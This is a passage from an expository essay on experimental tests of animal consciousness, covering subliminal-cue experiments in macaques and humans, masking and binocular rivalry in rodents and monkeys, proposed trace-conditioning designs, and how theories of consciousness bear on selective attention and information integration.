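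In desideratum 1c, "double dissociation" means this kind of reversal. It suits tests on animals because they don't have to answer questions. An animal can learn through rewards to do the opposite of what a stimulus suggests, and the experimenter can check whether it still does so when the stimulus is very brief.

Schmidt says that Merikle and Joordens's result can count as a special case of a strict double dissociation, because the usual effect of the word shrinks and then reverses as the word becomes easier to see. That interpretation assumes that more conscious information never reduces the usual effect, which is doubtful here because a volunteer who sees "RED" clearly can use it to predict green, and this strategy reverses the effect. A sceptic could say that volunteers were also faintly aware of the strongly masked words, but not aware enough to use them.

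### The monkey experiments

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) summarises a version without words. A star appears on one side of a screen, then a target appears on the opposite side, and a monkey earns a reward by looking at the target. If the monkey has learned that the two appear on opposite sides, it can use the star to work out where to look. But a sudden flash also draws attention to its own side, so if the monkey processes the star without using the rule, it should be slower to look at the target.

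According to Crump and Birch, the team tested four macaques and 145 adult humans. The star lasted 250 milliseconds on some trials and 17 or 33 on others. The team masked the brief star to keep it out of the humans' awareness, and says the monkeys' task used the same approach. In a baseline condition, two stars appeared and so gave no clue to the target's location.

The results for looking at the target were the same in both species:

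| | Star lasting 250 milliseconds | Star lasting 17 or 33 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| What humans reported | Most saw it. | They did not see it. |
| Humans' speed, compared with uninformative stars | Faster | Slower |
| Monkeys' speed, compared with uninformative stars | Faster | Slower |

The team also used a guessing game. One of two treasure chests on the screen held a reward, and the star always appeared at the empty one. Thirty-six human volunteers easily learned to choose the other chest when they could see the star. When the star was subliminal, they did significantly worse than chance (p = 0.021), although they reported no awareness of it. The monkeys also learned the rule when the star was shown for longer. With the subliminal star, they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials.

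If the brief star had had no effect on the monkeys, they would have been right about half the time. Instead they chose the chest it marked 56.5% of the time. The bias is small, but Ben-Haim and colleagues put the probability of such a result by chance at 0.00018. The monkeys evidently processed the star but failed to use it.

The full study, *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* (2021), consists of seven experiments. The team first established the reversal in humans, using both existing and new tasks, and then looked for it in monkeys. They replicated it in two tasks, so it is less likely to be an accident of one design. They tested only four monkeys, but each completed many trials, so the small number limits conclusions about how common the effect is among macaques more than conclusions about whether these monkeys showed it.

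Ben-Haim and colleagues report that the monkeys learned to use the longer star. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* describes an effect in people that suggests another possible explanation for the reversal. For about a tenth of a second after a flash, people respond faster to a target in the same place, but after a longer delay they respond more slowly there. If the longer star also began longer before the target, this effect alone could have given the opposite side an advantage. But that advantage should appear from the start, so a reversal that grows with practice is better evidence that the monkeys used the rule.

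### Is one task enough?

In *Animal consciousness*, Hampton calls the experiments clever and well conducted but denies that they establish a double dissociation. He requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two behavioural outcomes. Ben-Haim's team manipulated only how long the star appeared, and the looking and guessing games were versions of a single test. The monkey results also don't meet Schmidt and Vorberg's standard, which allows a single manipulation but requires two measures. The humans' reports could serve as a direct measure, but the monkeys made no reports.

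Hampton is right about the strict term. But as his own example from memory research shows, meeting the strict standard would make it more certain that the monkeys have two separate systems and still leave open whether either is conscious. In both monkeys and humans, damage to the temporal lobes destroys kinds of memory that humans experience consciously, while damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, impairs kinds that are often unconscious. These two manipulations affect two different outcomes, as the strict term requires. Yet Hampton notes that people who are agnostic about animal consciousness still want independent evidence that monkeys are aware of some of their memories and not others.

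Even without a second task, the reversal rules out the explanation that a longer star merely provides more of something that always helps. If it did, the brief star would have helped a little or not at all, but it made the monkeys do worse than they did with uninformative stars.

### The signal-strength confound

A less simple explanation is still possible. A star shown for 250 milliseconds is a stronger signal than one shown for 17, and a stronger signal may be easier to learn from whether or not anyone is conscious of it. Crump and Birch call this a persistent problem in the science of consciousness.

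The reversal does not remove the problem, because one signal can have two effects that begin at different strengths. Suppose that even a weak signal attracts attention, but only a strong one allows an animal to apply the rule. With invented numbers, the time taken to find the target would change like this:

| Star | Effect of attention going to the star | Effect of applying the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
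| Uninformative | None | None | No change |
| Weak | 20 milliseconds slower | None | 20 milliseconds slower |
| Strong | 20 milliseconds slower | 60 milliseconds faster | 40 milliseconds faster |

A machine could work like this and would show the same reversal as the monkeys. So we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the monkeys consciously perceived the strong signal.

Ben-Haim's team tried to separate awareness from signal strength in two further experiments on humans. In one, they told some volunteers about the subliminal star partway through the guessing game. Many then began to see it, and did nearly as well as people who had been shown the star for longer. The star was no stronger than before, so Crump and Birch take this to suggest that awareness made the difference.

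In the other experiment, the team explained the rule at the start, so nobody had to learn it. Volunteers still did better than chance when they reported seeing the star and worse than chance when they reported not seeing it. They knew the rule but could not apply it to a star they did not see, which counts against the idea that people did badly with the brief star only because it was too weak to teach them the rule.

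These are good controls, but they hold constant only the signal on the screen. People who know that a star is coming can pay attention to it, and attention may strengthen the brain's response to the same flash. Likewise, when people see a star on one trial and miss it on another, their brains may have responded more strongly on the trial when they saw it. Keeping the stimulus constant therefore removes the more obvious difference in duration, but it may leave a difference in the strength of the brain's response.

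It is also unclear what the volunteers experienced before they knew about the star. Schmidt (2015) argues in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* that researchers cannot interpret a judgement of "not seen" in isolation. The volunteers may have had no experience of the star, or a faint one that they didn't think worth mentioning, as Phillips suspects of patients with blindsight. If they had a faint one, the experiment compared clear experience with faint experience, and we would still not know whether people can apply the rule with no experience at all.

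Even if awareness explains the human results, it might not explain the monkeys' results. Nobody could tell a monkey about the star and then ask whether it now saw the star. Crump and Birch point out that the team implicitly argues by analogy that signal strength is an implausible explanation in macaques, because it is implausible in humans and macaques are very like humans.

Crump and Birch find this persuasive for macaques, but only because macaque brains are so similar to human brains. That similarity already makes it very likely that macaques are conscious. For a bee, a crab or an octopus, the human experiments would do little to rule out signal strength as the explanation. The test is therefore most convincing for the animals whose consciousness was least in doubt. In an invented example, an observer who is 90% confident that macaques are conscious, and who gives the monkeys' result a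 likelihood ratio of 6, ends up about 98% confident. The same observer is 30% confident that bees are conscious, and gives an identical result in bees a ratio of only 1.5 because the analogy with humans is weaker. Their confidence about bees rises to 39%.

### Could salience and working memory explain it?

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, proposes an explanation of the monkeys' behaviour that does not mention experience. Animals innately tend to turn towards a sudden flash. They can override this tendency only if the stimulus is salient enough to enter working memory, which keeps information available for a task. The stimulus can then engage higher cognitive processes that suppress the innate response. A 17-millisecond star is not salient enough, so the innate response prevails. Gutfreund accepts that in humans a stimulus salient enough to enter working memory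 also triggers awareness. But he thinks the results are equally consistent with monkeys learning to look away without being aware of the star.

This account fits the invented figures above and plausibly describes what happens in the monkey's brain. Whether it competes with an explanation in terms of consciousness depends on one's theory. A supporter of global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to brain-wide broadcast, might say that Gutfreund has described much of what happens when a monkey becomes conscious of the star. A higher-order theorist would want to know whether the monkey also represents its own seeing. Someone who thinks that working memory often operates unconsciously will see the account as a complete rival.

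"Equally consistent" is also a stronger claim than it seems, because two hypotheses can both be compatible with a result even though one makes it more probable. To show that the monkeys' reversal is not evidence of consciousness, Gutfreund would have to show that a non-conscious monkey would be just as likely to produce it. The human experiments give at least some reason to doubt this, because people who did not report seeing the star failed to use it even when they knew the rule. Gutfreund replies that interpreting the monkeys through human reports is circular, but that objection applies to any test validated on people.

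Hampton is less pessimistic than Gutfreund, who thinks science cannot answer the question. Hampton wants a theory of what consciousness does. Such a theory would have to explain why people need consciousness to look away from a star when they can learn complex motor skills, and even the rules of an artificial grammar, without it. Consciousness may be necessary to override an automatic response. The word game and the colour experiment fit this idea, since both require people to resist what the hidden word suggests. So does the experiment Birch describes, in which only people who saw the arrowheads adapted when the rule was reversed.

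Dung's argument does not strictly need such a theory. If experiments reliably show that people fail at a task without consciousness, that is some evidence about closely related animals, even if nobody knows why people fail. But the explanation matters more the further an animal is from us. A bee might use the rule without consciousness if people need it only because of some peculiarity of primate attention. The bee's success would be much better evidence if overriding an automatic response requires consciousness in any brain.

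### Blindsight in monkeys

Hampton also disputes Ben-Haim and colleagues' claim to have departed from all previous attempts to study consciousness. He considers research on blindsight the closest precedent. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published an experiment on monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex. The monkeys failed to report that a stimulus had appeared in the affected part of their visual field, yet they could indicate where it was, as human patients with blindsight can.

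Healthy monkeys can show a similar gap. In a later experiment, Hampton and two colleagues masked targets to make them harder to detect. At some levels of masking, monkeys reported that no target had appeared but could still locate the target.

These experiments have an advantage over the star task. They include a rough direct measure as well as an indirect one, because a monkey's response that nothing was there works somewhat like the comment Weiskrantz asked his patients to make. They also compare two responses to equally weak stimuli, so a difference in stimulus strength cannot explain why the monkey locates the target but does not report it.

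However, the two measures do not match in the way Schmidt requires, because reporting whether a target appeared is a different task from reporting where it appeared. Choosing between locations may be easier, because a monkey can compare them and pick the likelier one, however faint the difference. Reporting a target also depends on how much evidence the monkey needs before it reports that one appeared. A cautious monkey might faintly experience the target and still give the response for an empty screen, which is the explanation Phillips offers for human blindsight.

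The star task avoids both difficulties because the monkey never has to say whether it saw anything, but researchers have to rely on human reports to decide which stars count as subliminal. The two kinds of experiment support each other to some extent. Caution about reporting can't explain why a brief star sends monkeys to the wrong chest, and the star's duration can't explain why monkeys in the other kind of experiment locate targets whose presence they deny. A sceptic could use a different explanation for each experiment, but that account would be more complicated than the view that monkeys, like humans, have both conscious and unconscious vision.

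### Beyond monkeys

Ben-Haim's team was still testing dogs when it published its monkey results. It published those first because the monkeys learned the task quickly, according to the Yale Daily News article *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*.

Slow learning makes the task harder to use more widely. An animal that never learns the rule with a long, obvious star cannot show the reversal, whether or not it is conscious. The task also depends on the animal automatically turning towards a flash. A species that flees from sudden lights would already move towards the target, so the experimenter would have to put the target on the same side as the flash.

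*Sex dependency of subconscious visual perception*, a study of people, suggests one way to make the task more informative. It used masked cues lasting about 16 milliseconds, some of which indicated the right location and others the wrong one. An animal that is automatically drawn to a brief cue should do better when the cue is right and worse when it is wrong. If the cue merely disturbed the animal, it should do worse in both cases.

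The hardest problem is deciding how brief a stimulus must be to be subliminal. Human reports are a reasonable guide for macaques, whose visual system is much like ours, but a 17-millisecond flash might be visible to a bee or have no effect on a crab. Crump and Birch therefore propose varying the duration gradually and looking for a point at which performance changes abruptly. Because signal strength could still explain an abrupt change in one task, they would also check whether the same threshold appears in other tasks that people do better with conscious perception.

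## How do masking and multistable perception strengthen a test?

In the monkey experiments, the star shown for longer was also the stronger signal, so the reversal might not reflect a difference in awareness. An experiment that meets Desideratum 3a addresses this problem by changing whether the animal consciously perceives a stimulus while keeping the stimulus as constant as possible. Scientists who study human consciousness have several techniques for this, and Dung thinks researchers could use them on animals.

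He includes 3a only to improve tests that already satisfy one of the first three desiderata. The techniques change awareness in humans, but they don't show which behaviour depends on awareness. For example, a rat may notice a faint pattern less often if a second pattern follows it. The second pattern interferes with the first, but a simple machine that averaged everything arriving within a tenth of a second would have the same weakness. The interference is informative when it disrupts behaviour that humans seem to need consciousness for, especially if it leaves other behaviour intact.

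### Backward masking

In backward masking, the mask comes a few hundredths of a second after the target, and people fail to see a target that they would otherwise have seen. Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2019), in *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats*, describe an experiment in which five people tried to detect a small striped disc. The mask worked best with these timings:

| Time | What happens on the screen |
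|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | The striped disc appears. |
| 23.5 milliseconds | The disc disappears. |
| 50 milliseconds | The mask, a ring of crossed stripes, appears around the place where the disc was. |
| 150 milliseconds | The mask disappears. |

The mask's effect depended on the time between the start of the target and the start of the mask. The mask interfered more when it began 50 milliseconds after the disc than when it began at the same time or 100 milliseconds after. It also didn't have to cover the disc. As *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness* explains, a mask that doesn't overlap the target stimulates different cells in the retina, so the two signals must interfere mainly in the cortex.

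The timings depend on the images. *Prelude to Passion*, a study of how the brain responds to unseen drug and sexual cues, showed targets for 33 milliseconds because some people in earlier experiments had begun to recognise masked faces at 40. Masking also occurs in hearing, so Dung thinks the technique could be used with more species.

Backward masking keeps the target's duration, brightness and position constant. Experimenters vary whether a mask follows the target, or how soon, and this affects whether people see the target. But masking also changes the brain's response to it. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* links backward masking to a loss of the later part of neurons' response to the target.

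### Multistable perception

In binocular rivalry, the experimenter shows a different image to each eye, for example vertical stripes to the left eye and horizontal stripes to the right. According to *Binocular rivalry under naturalistic geometry*, people usually see one image for a short time, then the other, with a shifting patchwork of both during the switches. The switches continue at irregular intervals although neither image changes.

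In a variant called continuous flash suppression, bright patterns flashed repeatedly to one eye hide a steady image shown to the other. Stein and Sterzer (2014), in *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression*, say that this can keep an image invisible for several seconds, whereas backward masking works only on very brief images.

Rivalry between the eyes is one kind of multistable perception, and Dung notes that other senses have their own kinds. In a well-known example from hearing, a low tone, a high tone, the same low tone and a short silence repeat in that order. Listeners sometimes hear a single galloping rhythm and sometimes two separate streams, one of low tones and one of high tones. If the difference in pitch is moderate, what they hear switches back and forth.

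| Technique | What stays constant | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backward masking | The target | The presence or timing of the mask, and whether people see the target |
| Binocular rivalry | Both images | Which image people see |
| Alternating tones | The whole sequence of sounds | Whether people hear one rhythm or two streams |

Multistable perception gives better control than masking because the stimulus stays the same while the animal's perception changes. But the experimenter doesn't decide when the perception changes, and so needs some way to find out what the animal perceives at each moment.

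### Does masking work in animals?

Dung cites Dell and colleagues' 2019 experiment as evidence that masking occurs in rats, but the results support this less strongly than the citation suggests. Seven rats held their noses in a central port and earned sugar water by moving to a side port when a striped disc appeared. The disc lasted 48 milliseconds, and on some trials a 72-millisecond mask began 50 milliseconds after the disc appeared. The rats needed 52 to 106 days of training, and each then completed thousands of trials.

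The mask made the rats respond more often whether or not there was a disc. It raised false alarms by 12%, and it also raised the number of correct detections. Dell and colleagues therefore used a measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to detect something from a general readiness to respond:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. Suppose a mask raises a rat's hit rate from 80% to 85% and its false-alarm rate from 28% to 40%. The rat then responds to more discs, but its d′ falls from 1.42 to 1.29, because most of the extra responses come from a greater readiness to respond.

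On average the real rats' d′ was lower with the mask, but the difference was not statistically significant across the group (p = 0.31). It was significant in three of the seven rats, and all three had the fainter of two masks. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats*, Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2018) had seven rats tell vertical from horizontal stripes. Masks made the rats worse at this, but the size of the effect didn't depend on the mask's timing in the regular way it does in humans. Together the experiments show that masks can worsen rats' performance, but not that rats have the same kind of masking as people.

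The evidence from mice is better. In *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex* (Gale, Strawder and colleagues, 2024), mice and people had to indicate where a pattern had briefly appeared. According to the Allen Institute, where the team works, 16 mice turned a small wheel towards the pattern for a treat and 16 people pressed keys. A mask on both sides of the screen caused errors in both species. The people also reported seeing the pattern less clearly as their errors increased. According to Tiny Blue Dot's *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice*, a summary of the project, the mask was effective when it began 17 milliseconds after the pattern, but the mice could locate the pattern again once the interval passed 50 milliseconds.

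Gale and colleagues then used light to silence the mice's primary visual cortex just as the mask's signal would have arrived, and the mice went back to choosing correctly. The pattern's signal must already have travelled far enough to guide a choice. The Allen Institute takes the errors in the masked condition to imply that the mice were no longer aware of the pattern. That is possible, but the project's model of the errors doesn't include awareness. In the model, the first one or two nerve impulses from the pattern are enough for a correct choice, and later impulses from the mask disrupt decisions that take longer. A mouse could make these errors whether or not it had been aware of the pattern.

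Masking also works in monkeys. Hamutal Slovin and others found that monkeys judged a target's orientation less accurately and more slowly when the mask followed it sooner.

### Do animals have multistable perception?

Dung credits Logothetis and Schall (1990) with adapting binocular rivalry to monkeys. Monkeys can learn to report which of two images they see, and experimenters can then compare these reports with brain activity. In macaques, about a fifth of the neurons in early visual areas respond less to their preferred image when the animal reports that the other image has replaced it, according to the summary in *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* (Bassler, Emming and colleagues, 2026).

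Bassler and colleagues say it is unknown whether rodents have binocular rivalry. They showed drifting stripes to one eye of eight awake mice and flashing patterns to the other, and recorded 1,004 neurons that responded to the stripes. The conflict suppressed 30% of these neurons, enhanced 13% and left the rest unaffected. The mice watched without reporting what they saw, so nobody knows whether the stripes disappeared for them.

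The team also repeated the experiment on five of the mice under anaesthesia, and the suppression persisted. Earlier research had found similar suppression in anaesthetised macaques. These results bear on a disagreement about what multistable perception shows. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* counts it, together with susceptibility to illusions, as one of six indicators of consciousness, while Dung uses it only to improve other tests. The results favour Dung's approach, since at least one part of rivalry, the suppression of one eye's signal by the other's, doesn't seem to require consciousness. They don't show that full alternation can occur without consciousness. After the conflict ended, the neurons' responses to the stripes recovered only when the mice were awake.

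Mice do show another kind of multistable perception. When two sets of stripes drift across each other, people sometimes see one surface moving in a single direction and sometimes two transparent surfaces moving in different directions. *Tug-of-Peace*, a study of visual rivalry, describes how experimenters can use a reflex to infer which of these a mouse perceives. When a large pattern moves, the eyes follow it slowly, then jump back. In ambiguous displays, the slow movement follows the direction that currently dominates perception, so the mouse doesn't have to learn to report what it sees. Birds and fish have the same reflex, so researchers can try the method on them too.

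### Trace conditioning with a mask

Dung points out that animal studies of trace conditioning don't compare unmasked signals with masked ones. He proposes checking whether the animal can learn only when the signal is unmasked. If the animal learns just as well from masked signals, its success on the ordinary test is poor evidence of consciousness.

The change is difficult because the 250-millisecond signal in the human eyeblink experiments is too long for backward masking. A shorter signal would solve that, but the mask would then appear between the signal and the puff of air. If a mask came before every puff, the animal could ignore the signal and learn to blink at the mask. The following design avoids both problems, though its timings are only examples that an experimenter would have to adjust for each species.

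1. The animal sees either vertical or horizontal stripes for 33 milliseconds. A puff follows only the vertical stripes, 1,250 milliseconds after they appear.
2. The same mask follows both kinds of stripes, so it gives no clue to whether a puff is coming.
3. For one group of animals, the mask begins 50 milliseconds after the stripes do. For the other group it begins after 400 milliseconds, too late to hide them.
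4. After training, both groups see the stripes with the late mask. Animals that learned something from masked stripes, but couldn't express it while the stripes were masked, now have a chance to show it.
5. In a separate task, the animals learn to go left for vertical stripes and right for horizontal ones. The experimenter then checks whether they still choose correctly more than half the time with the early mask.

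Both groups see the same images for the same length of time, and only the timing of the mask differs. The fifth step shows whether any information about the masked stripes reached the parts of the brain that control behaviour.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the late-mask group learns to blink, and masked stripes still guide left-right choices. | The animals processed the masked stripes but could not learn from them across the gap. This supports conscious perception of the visible stripes. |
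| Only the late-mask group learns, and masked stripes have no effect on any behaviour. | The mask may simply have destroyed the signal, so the support is weak. |
| Both groups learn equally well. | The mask doesn't work in this species, or the animals can do this kind of learning without awareness. |
| Neither group learns. | The task was too difficult, and the result says almost nothing about consciousness. |

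Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conscious animal passes the ordinary test with probability 0.4 and a non-conscious one with probability 0.2. A pass then raises an observer's confidence that the animal is conscious from 30% to 46%. The pattern in the first row of the table is harder to produce. If a conscious animal shows it with probability 0.3 and a non-conscious one with probability 0.05, seeing it raises the same observer's confidence from 30% to 72%. The new test misses more conscious animals, but a positive result is stronger evidence of consciousness.

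People should do the masked version too, because the existing human experiments mostly examine whether people know how the signal and the puff are related. If people learned as well from stripes they couldn't see as from stripes they could, an animal's failure to do the same would tell us little about its awareness.

Continuous flash suppression could hide a signal of the usual length, but Stein and Sterzer point out that it seems to allow less unconscious processing of complex images than backward masking does. An animal might then fail to learn because the flashing removed too much information. A result found with both techniques would be more convincing than a result found with only one.

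### The star task with equal durations

Dung's other proposal is to give the hidden and visible stars in the star task the same duration and vary only the masking. One way is to show the star for 33 milliseconds on every trial, followed by identical masks on both sides of the screen, either 50 or 200 milliseconds after the star begins. The target always appears on the side opposite the star, 400 milliseconds after the star begins. On baseline trials, a star appears on each side, so the stars don't indicate where the target will appear, and the masks follow at the same two intervals.

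The interval between star and target is constant, so shifts of attention after a flash would affect both conditions equally and could not produce a reversal.

If monkeys find the target faster than baseline when the mask is late and more slowly than baseline when it is early, the star's duration cannot explain the reversal. This result would best support conscious perception. If the early-masked star has no effect, the mask may have removed its signal, and the result no longer resembles the human double dissociation. If the monkeys are faster in both conditions, they can either see the star despite the mask or use the rule without awareness. If they are slower in both, 33 milliseconds may be too short for them to learn the rule, and the experimenter should show the star for longer in both conditions.

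Even after the best result, a sceptic could say that an early mask cuts short the brain's response to the star, leaving enough of it to attract attention but too little to support the rule.

### The mask is also a stimulus

Dung acknowledges that a masked display differs physically from an unmasked one, and the rats' false alarms show that this difference can matter. An experimenter who compared trials with and without a mask and counted only correct detections would have concluded that the mask helped.

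Using the same mask at two delays reduces the problem, because both conditions then contain the same images. It also helps to put identical masks at every possible target location, as Gale and colleagues did, and to measure sensitivity with d′. In monkeys, experimenters can produce masking without showing a mask on the screen. *Similar neural and perceptual masking effects of low-power optogenetic stimulation* describes macaques that were worse at detecting a dim target when experimenters stimulated their visual cortex directly with light. This keeps the display constant but still adds a signal inside the brain. Of these techniques, only multistable perception adds no signal.

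### Awareness and performance

Masking usually makes people less accurate as well as less aware, and in Gale and colleagues' experiment the two declined together. An animal that fails with masked stimuli may therefore fail because it lacks information, not because it lacks awareness. But accuracy and awareness don't always decline together. In *Fast saccades to faces during the feedforward sweep*, people detected masked faces and houses with remarkable accuracy even when they indicated that they had seen nothing.

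The usual remedy is *performance matching*, which compares two conditions with the same accuracy but different awareness. Persaud and colleagues did this with the blindsight patient GY by weakening the stimuli on his good side. In the conditioning experiment above, suppose the animals choose correctly between left and right 95% of the time with visible stripes and 70% with masked ones. The experimenter could make the visible stripes fainter until accuracy also fell to 70%. If the animals still learned to blink from the faint stripes but not from the masked ones, a lack of information would be a much less plausible explanation for the difference.

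But the faint stripes differ from the masked ones, so this method gives up some of the constancy that masking was meant to provide. Experimenters can preserve more of it when a mask works best at a middle interval, as it did at 50 milliseconds for Dell and colleagues' human volunteers. There should then be a shorter and a longer interval at which accuracy is equal. If people report seeing the target more often at one of these intervals than at the other, experimenters can test animals at both, with the same target and mask. However, the animals must show the same dip in accuracy at a middle interval, which the rats in the 2018 experiment did not.

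Stein and Sterzer give a reason not to rely on matched conditions alone. Many experiments with continuous flash suppression include a control condition in which both eyes see the target, but that condition differs from the main one in more than awareness and may be less sensitive. They recommend looking for opposite effects in the two conditions, which a difference in sensitivity cannot produce. Combining performance matching with the reversal in the star task would therefore deal with more alternative explanations than either alone.

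### Thresholds that come from human reports

Scientists calibrate masking against verbal reports, as Birch notes, so the timings may be wrong for another species, and even for some humans. Neuroscience News' *Babies Can See Things That Adults Cannot* reports an experiment by Yusuke Nakashima and colleagues in which young infants perceived masked objects that adults could not see. A mask may work by disrupting signals that loop back within the visual cortex, and infants may not yet have enough of these loops for this to happen. If so, an animal whose brain relies less on such loops could see images that a mask completely hides from us. A short duration also isn't enough to make an image subliminal. Dell and colleagues' rats could tell vertical from horizontal stripes shown for only 16 milliseconds without a mask.

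Human reports also depend on how cautious people are, so Schmidt recommends changing visibility in regular steps and comparing all the answers, instead of analysing only the trials on which people said they saw nothing. With animals, an experimenter can vary the timing of the mask in regular steps, much as Crump and Birch suggest varying the duration of a stimulus. This locates the range of timings at which the mask works, but it doesn't prove that the animal's experience changes within that range.

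### Reports of rivalry

A monkey that presses one lever for vertical stripes and another for horizontal ones might be reporting an experience, or an unconscious process might be settling on one image and triggering the matching lever. Experimenters can catch careless or random responses by mixing in trials in which both eyes see the same image, but these trials cannot distinguish an accurate unconscious decision from an accurate report of experience.

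Using reflexive eye movements instead of trained reports avoids the worry that training has created the decision. These reflexes also make it possible to test multistable perception in animals whose eyes share little of the visual field. Rodents have less overlap than primates, and in Bassler and colleagues' mice the amount of suppression depended heavily on which eye saw the preferred image. Drifting stripes can fill most of the visual field without showing each eye a different image, and alternating sounds don't require vision. But desideratum 1a excludes reflexes as evidence of consciousness, so while a reflex can indicate which interpretation currently dominates in the animal's brain, another behaviour has to provide the evidence.

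Trace conditioning could be that behaviour. An experimenter might first teach an animal that a puff comes one second after a leftward-moving pattern disappears, but not after a rightward-moving one. Later the animal would see a pattern that can appear to move either way. The pattern would disappear while the animal's eyes were following one direction, and the experimenter would record whether the animal blinked about a second later. If it blinked mainly after following the pattern left, the learned response would depend on how the animal had perceived an unchanging stimulus, which signal strength on the screen could not explain. The animal might still have used its own eye movements as the cue, so the experimenter would need to show that leftward eye movements don't produce the blink by themselves.

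## Why test for selective attention and information integration?

Researchers could take the best theory of human consciousness and check which animals meet its conditions, instead of comparing animals' behaviour with ours. Birch argues that this can't settle whether an animal is conscious. Dung agrees that inferring the answer directly from a theory is a problem, but he thinks theories can still help because several of them connect consciousness with the same few capacities. These include selective attention (desideratum 2a), information integration (2b) and metacognition, which has its own experimental literature.

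### Why not apply a theory directly?

Dung gives three reasons. Researchers disagree deeply about which theory is true, and the theories are too vague to say which animals qualify. A theory could also be true of people but false of other animals, because different species often evolve different ways to do the same job. Insects and mammals can both see, for example, but they have very different eyes.

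Global workspace theory is an example of how much this vagueness matters. In people, the systems that receive the brain's broadcast include those for speech, planning and reasoning. A dog has no system for speech, so it is unclear whether its brain broadcasts widely enough. Birch finds that the theory doesn't specify how many of the receiving systems a brain could lose before the broadcast stopped counting. If any broadcast is enough, very simple robots are conscious, but requiring the full human set would rule out every other animal. To draw the line in between, we would first have to know which animals are conscious, which is what we wanted to use the theory to find out.

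Merker's midbrain theory is less demanding. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have applied it to insects. They argue that the insect brain's central complex, like part of the vertebrate midbrain, combines information from the senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings. If the midbrain is enough for consciousness in people, the central complex should be enough in insects.

But it is hard to show that the midbrain is enough for consciousness in people, because the evidence has to come from people without a working cortex, who can't report their experiences. In a study of patients waking from anaesthesia, the experimenters took opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, but Birch objects that unconscious people sometimes obey simple commands too. Blindsight also counts against the theory, because people with blindsight report a loss of sight although their midbrain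 is intact.

Birch calls the resulting problem the *dilemma of demandingness*. Human reports strongly support the claim that a healthy human brain with a full workspace is enough for consciousness, but no other animal meets that condition. More animals meet weaker conditions, but the human evidence that those conditions are enough is weaker. In *Fishnition*, Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021) describe a similar risk of applying human theories too narrowly or too broadly.

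The dilemma is serious for anyone who expects a theory to settle the question. It is less serious for someone who only wants to become more or less confident, because they need only a capacity that conscious animals are more likely to have than non-conscious ones, not a condition that guarantees consciousness. A milder form of the dilemma still remains. Integration as rich as ours would be strong evidence of consciousness, but few animals could show it, and the simple kinds that many animals could show would be weaker evidence.

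### Do the theories really agree?

An example shows how much Dung gains by relying on several theories at once. Suppose an observer is 30% confident that an animal is conscious and considers three theories equally likely. A test result would raise this confidence to 90% if the first theory is true, and would make no difference if either of the others is. Assuming the result doesn't affect how likely the theories are, the observer should end up 50% confident. If the result would also raise confidence to 50% under the second theory, the overall figure would be 57%. Agreement between theories helps, but most of the increase in this example comes from the first theory, under which the result is strong evidence.

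The table adds one theory, *attention schema theory*, to those already described. *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues, 2019) defends it. According to this theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and this model leads people to believe that they have subjective experience.

| Theory | Selective attention | Information integration | Metacognition |
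|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Necessary, on the standard interpretation | Necessary and sufficient if it is brain-wide | Relevant, because the brain may have to broadcast a state before it can represent it |
| Attention schema theory | Necessary | Relevant, because attention makes a signal available across the brain | Necessary, in the form of a model of one's own attention |
| Higher-order theories | Relevant at most | Necessary to some degree, but not sufficient | Necessary, and sufficient if it is of the right kind |
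| Recurrent processing theory | Not necessary | Sufficient if signals loop back, even within one sense | Not necessary |
| Integrated information theory | Not necessary | Necessary and sufficient, as measured by Φ | Not necessary |
| Midbrain theories | Relevant, because the midbrain turns the animal towards objects | Sufficient if it combines the senses to guide action | Not necessary |

Every theory in the table gives integration some role, but the agreement is partly verbal because they don't all mean the same thing by it. In global workspace theory, integration makes information available for planning, memory and speech. In recurrent processing theory, it can take place entirely within the visual system. Integrated information theory measures it with Φ, which depends on how a system is physically organised, so two animals could behave alike and differ in Φ. If a rat combines a sound with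 its memory of a place, a global workspace theorist may take that as evidence of consciousness, but a defender of recurrent processing may reply that the rat could have heard the sound consciously without combining it with anything.

Graziano and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that the theories agree but use different vocabularies, which has hidden the agreement. They say attention strengthens a signal until systems across the brain can use it, as in global workspace theory. People then claim to have experiences because the brain also holds information about its own processing, which is close to what higher-order theorists think. This is plausible for the theories they try to reconcile, but they leave out recurrent processing, integrated information and midbrain theories. The reconciliation also depends on denying that subjective experience exists as people ordinarily think of it. Someone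 who wants to know whether a fish feels anything may not accept that premise.

Even if attention is necessary for consciousness, an animal that has it may not be conscious. Every conscious animal would pass a perfect test of attention, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be 1 divided by the proportion of non-conscious animals that also have attention. If half of them have it, the ratio is 2, and a pass raises our confidence that an animal is conscious from 30% to 46%. If nine in ten have it, a pass raises our confidence only to 32%. A failure would rule out consciousness in both cases. So theories that make attention necessary give us a good negative test, but Dung is looking for positive tests, and for that, attention also has to be uncommon in animals that aren't conscious.

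### Attention in archerfish

Dung's main evidence for selective attention in an animal comes from archerfish, which shoot down insects with jets of water. Experimenters can train them to shoot at shapes on a screen above the tank.

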